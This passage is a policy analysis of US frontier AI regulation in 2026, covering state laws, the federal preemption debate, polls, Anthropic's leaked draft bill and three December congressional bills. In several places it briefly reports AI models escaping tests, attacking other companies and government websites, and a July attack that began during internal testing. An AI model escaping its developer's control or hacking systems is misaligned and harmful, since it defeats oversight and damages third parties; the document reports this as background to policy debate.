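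- **Illinois's SB 315** also takes effect at the start of 2027. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) called it the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, beginning in 2028.

California's law makes part of self-regulation a legal duty. A company still writes its own safety framework, but the state can fine it for not following it. This makes it risky to quietly drop promised safeguards, but it also gives companies some reason to promise less, since a vague framework is harder to violate.

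The fines are small. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue, or less than a day's income, for the smallest company that New York's law covers, and a much smaller share for OpenAI or Google. The reporting duties probably matter more, because they give officials information that federal law doesn't require companies to report. California doesn't license frontier models or require approval before a release, so its law could help officials notice a danger but doesn't give them a way to stop it.

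### Whether Congress should override the states

The case for federal preemption is stronger for frontier models than for many other products. A developer usually trains one model and sells it everywhere, so it can't easily make a safer version for California. If one large state sets a strict rule, companies may follow it nationwide, so people in Texas or Tennessee would live under a policy they had no vote on. The models' most dangerous abilities also concern national security. Federal officials, unlike most state officials, can see classified intelligence and run classified tests.

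Supporters also worry about the cost of complying with 50 sets of rules. This argument is strong for AI law in general, since states have passed many different laws on chatbots, hiring and other uses. It's weaker for the three frontier laws, which overlap a good deal and apply to very large companies. A developer that reports every serious incident within 72 hours will usually meet California's 15-day deadline too. The differences could multiply as more states pass laws, but so far these companies can afford to follow the strictest law.

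Opponents reply that there is no federal standard to replace state laws. In 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 against a moratorium that would have left this gap, and companies' voluntary promises don't fill it. States can also act sooner and try different approaches. Illinois, for example, will find out whether annual audits work, and Congress could copy them or learn from their failure. But state agencies may lack the staff to understand the reports they receive, and several would compete for the same few experts.

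Trump could not override state AI laws by executive order, but his Justice Department could challenge them in court. The law firm Pillsbury noted that the department had joined xAI's lawsuit against a Colorado law on discrimination by automated systems. A victory there wouldn't necessarily help against SB 53, which deals with catastrophic risks. The June order did not address preemption, according to Davis Wright Tremaine, though the administration had made it a priority six months earlier.

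One possible argument is that a state can't regulate a national market. The Supreme Court made that argument harder in 2023, when it upheld a California ban on selling pork from pigs kept in very small spaces, although nearly all the farms were in other states. Companies could also argue that compulsory safety reports violate their freedom of speech, and courts have sometimes accepted that argument for other kinds of disclosure. The administration would have a surer route through Congress, but it would need Democratic votes in the Senate.

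Democrats would probably want federal rules in return for overriding state ones, and when those rules took effect would matter as much as what they required. The FRONTIER Act would also require audits, but it would override new state duties before most of the federal ones began. Congress could avoid the gap by keeping each state requirement in force until its federal replacement took effect. Otherwise, a company could cancel the outside audits it promised Trump in September, and neither Illinois nor the federal government could force it to go ahead with them.

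## What Congress and the White House had done by December 2026

Congress could have turned the companies' promises into federal law, but it had few working days left before the election on 3 November. On 11 September, Solender counted four left for the House, all in the following week, before a six-week recess. Johnson planned to bring up only one AI measure in those days, the narrow bill on data centers. Even if it passed, it would not have addressed Coxon's concerns, because it did not cover the AI models themselves.

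Senate Republican leaders were in no hurry either. Republican senators held a policy lunch on 15 September, a week after Coxon resigned and a day after Trump's posts. Several told Roll Call that they had not discussed AI regulation there in any depth. The Commerce Committee markup that Cruz wanted was still only a possibility.

State law was probably part of the difficulty. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) cited a Reuters report on a draft by Senate negotiators, presumably the Thune–Klobuchar–Cruz bill. The draft would override state AI laws, give AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models. Many Democrats would have liked the duty of care and the power to block models, but Cantwell was wary of overriding state laws. In September this bill had looked the most likely to pass, but on 4 December *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim,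 Irwin and Ford, 2026) did not include it among the three "serious frontier AI bills on the table".

Other senators tried to fast-track two AI safety bills, but Republicans had blocked those attempts by the end of September, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) in *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. Senators usually fast-track a bill by asking all their colleagues to let it through without a debate, so one objection can stop it. The blocked attempts show that some Republicans firmly opposed these bills, but not how a full vote would have gone.

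Coxon probably helped change what Washington was arguing about. Lau and colleagues wrote that public attention moved from AI and cybersecurity in August to loss of human control in September, and they begin their account of the change with his resignation. But AI companies also disclosed more break-ins by their models that month, including attempts on US and Australian government websites, and these would have raised the question of control even if he had not resigned.

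### What the polls found

The public favored restraint much more than Republican leaders did. In an AP-NORC poll published on 8 October 2026, 64% of American adults said AI was developing too fast, including majorities of both parties, and only 8% said too slowly. In a September Quinnipiac poll, which Our World in Data cited in November, 73% were somewhat or very concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) also reported Quinnipiac findings that 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI, 74% did not trust the leaders of AI companies, and more than half expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives.

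The 91% is the least informative of these figures. Almost nobody opposes "safety guardrails" in the abstract, and the phrase could cover anything from the White House accord to the pause bill. Even Trump had said in Ireland that "we can put guardrails". The 73% combines people who are very worried with those only somewhat worried, and someone can be concerned about a danger without thinking it likely. AP-NORC's question is more useful because it offered an answer in each direction, and hardly anyone wanted faster progress.

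None of these results shows that Coxon changed anyone's mind. That would require answers to the same question from before and after 8 September. The closest baseline is the AI Policy Institute's earlier poll on kill switches, which found 86% support. The 91% figure came from a different pollster and a different question, so the difference doesn't show that support rose. Support for some kind of regulation was already so high that Coxon could hardly have added much to it.

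In the first week of December, the AI policy newsletter Transformer published its own poll on the 2028 presidential race. Hashim and colleagues reported that voters wanted the next president to back an AI slowdown. A slowdown is different from guardrails, and it goes further than Trump or Johnson would go and further than most of the bills in Congress.

### The midterms and the Democrats' plans

Democrats won the midterm elections and were due to take control of Congress in January. Sanders told CNN afterwards that AI had become "a major campaign issue all over the country". He had an obvious interest in thinking so, but some Republicans reached a similar conclusion. Representative Moran, the co-sponsor of the kill switch bill, argued in Transformer that Republicans who want to win in 2028 should respond to voters' worries about AI with safeguards that still let the country move fast.

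It's harder to say whether AI won the Democrats any seats. Anger about data centers overlapped with anger about electricity bills, and voters who felt both may never have thought about superintelligence. The AI industry and its critics both spent money on the midterms, so they evidently think elections matter to AI policy. Irwin expected AI money in the 2028 campaign to far exceed the midterm total.

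Many Democrats had treated AI as work for 2027 since the week Coxon resigned. Representative Joe Morelle of New York told Solender that it "should be one of our top priorities in the next Congress". Part of the 2027 agenda was already under way when Coxon resigned. In June, three months earlier, Lieu had promised that a House Democratic commission on AI would propose its own framework "by the end of the year", according to 860 AM The Answer's *Proposal to regulate AI development at federal level gets chilly reception*.

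The most concrete new idea was a select committee, which Congress sets up for a single subject. Senator Ruben Gallego, an Arizona Democrat, proposed a bipartisan one on AI in September, and Lieu had privately pitched the idea to House Democratic leaders. Most of Solender's sources thought it had wide support and a decent chance. Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, had not decided, and some members privately objected that it would compete with existing committees.

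A select committee could start quickly, since the House can create one without the Senate or the president. It would also save each committee from training its own experts. The senior Democrat who thought Coxon was wrong supported the idea for that reason, saying "it would be a waste" for his or her staff to spend time learning about AI in depth. But the House's recent select committees on climate change and China could only investigate and make recommendations. If an AI committee followed that model, the existing committees would still have to write and pass the law, and its pending report would give them another reason to wait.

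The new Democratic majority would be able to hold hearings, demand documents and choose which bills get a vote, but its bills would still need Republican votes in the Senate and face Trump's veto. Sanders, who had by then "declared" a national emergency over AI, could expect a more sympathetic Congress, though not necessarily one that would pass a pause.

### Anthropic's draft bill

Representative Greg Landsman, an Ohio Democrat, told Solender in September that regulating AI was "so straightforward" because everyone wanted it, "including the industry". On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026).

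Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or the model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically examine companies and their models. An evaluator who found such a risk would have to tell the department within 72 hours of finishing the assessment. Companies could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment did not depend on the results. The draft would also override some state laws.

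Under these limits, officials could not block a model that seemed likely to kill 40 people, or a far more dangerous one if they could not show that the harm was imminent. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it arguably made stopping a dangerous model legally harder than it already was. Commerce had used export controls against Anthropic's models in June without having to meet any such test.

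After its dispute with the Pentagon, Anthropic had some reason to want a narrow power. The company also said the draft reflected a framework it had been promoting since June, so it was not a retreat from what Amodei wrote in September. But a test strict enough to prevent political interference can also block justified intervention.

Safety advocates were furious about Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, and the phrase "viscerally angry" circulated. Four days after the leak, Anthropic said it would revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). The episode weakens Trump's claim that executives were asking for rules that would ruin them. It also gave Democrats a reason to write their own bills instead of starting from the industry's.

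### Three proposals in December

The three main proposals for frontier AI by 4 December were Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act. According to Hashim and colleagues, all three would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

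The FRONTIER Act changed most in its treatment of state laws. The July bill would have overridden some of them, and the discussion draft before it had gone further. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) thought that draft was the best federal framework anyone had proposed for frontier safety, but that it would do more harm than good because of its sweeping preemption. The revised bill lets stronger state laws stand, which meets one of the three demands in September's coalition letter.

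Trahan lost Republican support as a result. Jay Obernolte, who had led the July bill with her, was not formally on the new one, although she said they were still talking. His absence isn't surprising, since two of the original backers had wanted a single national standard. The election may have made compromise with Republicans seem less necessary to Democrats, but they would still need Republican votes in the Senate. The bill remained the least demanding of the three because it relied on independent verification organizations and set no binding federal safety standards.

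**The MONITOR Act** would create a licensing system requiring companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would have independent organizations do the checking. Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service.

This is the December bill with the clearest link to the week of Coxon's resignation. On 13 September, Schiff (2026) opened *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* with that week's "news and warnings" and asked whether Congress was "asleep at the wheel". He particularly liked the idea of independent monitors inside AI companies and wanted a law requiring them at every one. Amodei had offered the day before to let outside evaluators into Anthropic, and Altman had matched the offer, so Schiff was partly trying to make a voluntary promise compulsory.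 Schiff already took the danger seriously, writing that he had been hearing about the threat to humanity for years, but that week's warnings seem to have made him act sooner.

**The SAFE AI Act** comes from Representatives Sara Jacobs of California and Don Beyer of Virginia, both Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican. They published an outline on 19 November and a discussion draft about two weeks later. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used them internally or released them. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block the release of any model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties.

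Unlike the other two bills, the draft also directly addresses the speed of AI development. The Commerce Department's AI center could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what they put into development, presumably including computing power. It could also require a set level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues concluded that the center could in effect ban fully automated AI research. These powers would let the government slow companies down without the complete halt that Sanders and Casar wanted.

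The center would have to decide how to measure improvement before it could limit how much a company's models improve in six months. If it used scores on a few tests, a company could stay within the limit on those tests while its models improved quickly at something else. A limit on computing power would be easier to check but, like the pause bill's threshold, would weaken over time. The center would probably need both kinds of limit, and would have to revise them often.

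A legal limit would also help companies that want to slow down, because they would be much harder to sue for following a government order than for agreeing among themselves. In September, four paying customers of AI services filed a proposed class action accusing Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's company of breaking antitrust law by coordinating a slowdown, Lau and colleagues reported.

| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
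|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | Trahan | Schiff | Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer |
| Republican backers | None formally | None | Maloy |
| Who examines the models | Independent organizations | Independent organizations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main control | Government can block dangerous models | Approval before release | Government safety standards, before internal use as well as release |
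| Limits on the pace of development | No direct limits | No direct limits | Regulator can impose them |
| Stronger state laws | Remain | Remain | Remain |

Requiring a license to release a model would not have prevented the July attack, because it began in an internal test before release. Government evaluators already inside OpenAI might have helped, although a model under test may not yet count as in use. The SAFE AI Act's liability rule would have given Hugging Face a much clearer right to compensation.

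In *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), Jacobs complained that companies write their own rules while their models break out of tests and hack other companies. Her co-sponsor Beyer mentioned recent incidents and "the growing chorus of warnings from experts". Coxon had given one of those warnings, but the incidents would have supported the bill without him.

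Maloy praised the bill for leaving Utah room "to set safeguards of their own". She is only one Republican, but her preference for keeping state powers is notable because preemption had seemed necessary to win Republican votes.

The worst problem with the SAFE AI Act is delay. The commerce secretary would almost immediately get emergency powers to halt a model, but most of the other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in March 2027, they would begin in September 2028, four months before Trump leaves office. His administration would do most of the preparation but leave most of the enforcement to his successor. If Amodei's September forecast of a dangerous swarm of agents within 6 to 12 months was roughly right, the emergency power would be the only part of the law in force in time.

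### The White House after September

Trump's public position had changed little, but his administration was doing more. On 19 September he announced an "AI Force" and promised to appoint an AI czar. He also blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" for concern about AI and data centers, and said his administration would "not in any way hinder or stifle" the industry's growth. On 29 September he signed the voluntary accord with six companies, and he later put Jay Clayton in charge of the task force.

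The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the task force and the companies agreed on deadlines for four of its goals (Political Wire, *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines*, 2026). By 31 December, each company must set up an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor the safety of its models (Faisal, *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, 2026). The companies also set January dates for control standards and board reviews (Stan, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, 2026).

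Deadlines make the promises easier to check, because anyone can ask in January whether a company has hired an auditor. But a company that misses a deadline faces no penalty. The deadlines may require little new from Anthropic and OpenAI, which had already promised to let outside evaluators in, but could require more from Google and Musk's company, whose leaders had endorsed Amodei's essay without making the same commitment.

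The White House had recently asked officials at the Commerce Department's AI safety center to report informally to a White House office, according to an Associated Press report carried in PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The center, which Trump's officials now call the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, is supposed to be independent. The reporting arrangement might simply help the White House coordinate its work on AI, but it could also let political staff influence what the center tests or how it describes the results.

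That is awkward for all three December bills, which would put their regulator in the same department, and most awkward for the SAFE AI Act, which would have the government do the testing itself. Trahan had chosen Commerce partly so that the public could see the work. Congress could reduce the risk by requiring the regulator to publish its findings or by limiting the president's power to fire its head, although the courts might not allow that limit.

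There is some evidence that the administration had gone further in practice than Trump admitted. Hashim and colleagues wrote that the MONITOR Act's licensing system would "in effect" formalize the administration's current approach. If companies were waiting for officials' approval even though the June order was voluntary, Trump was already running a loose licensing system while telling the public that AI needed no guardrail except himself.

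### What had become law

By early December 2026, Congress had not enacted any of the main frontier AI proposals. The SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft, and the MONITOR Act was a few days old. The pause bill, the kill switch bill and Hawley and Blumenthal's testing bill were still pending, with about a month left before they lapsed.

The original FRONTIER Act went from draft to introduced bill in seven weeks, which *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an essay from July, called fast "for Congress on anything." But that bill never reached the House floor, and its revised version had lost its Republican co-leader by December.

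States had moved faster. On 9 September, the day after Coxon resigned, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws that create state systems for certifying independent AI evaluators and registering AI auditors. The laws were almost certainly not a response to Coxon, because the legislature had finished its session at the end of August. They could still matter to the White House accord, which depends on outside auditors, because a company that hired an auditor from California's register would have some evidence that the auditor was qualified.

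In September, Florida asked a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without independent safety guardrails, according to Lau and colleagues. If a judge agreed, a Republican-led state would win a conditional pause at one of the leading AI companies before Congress had voted on any pause.
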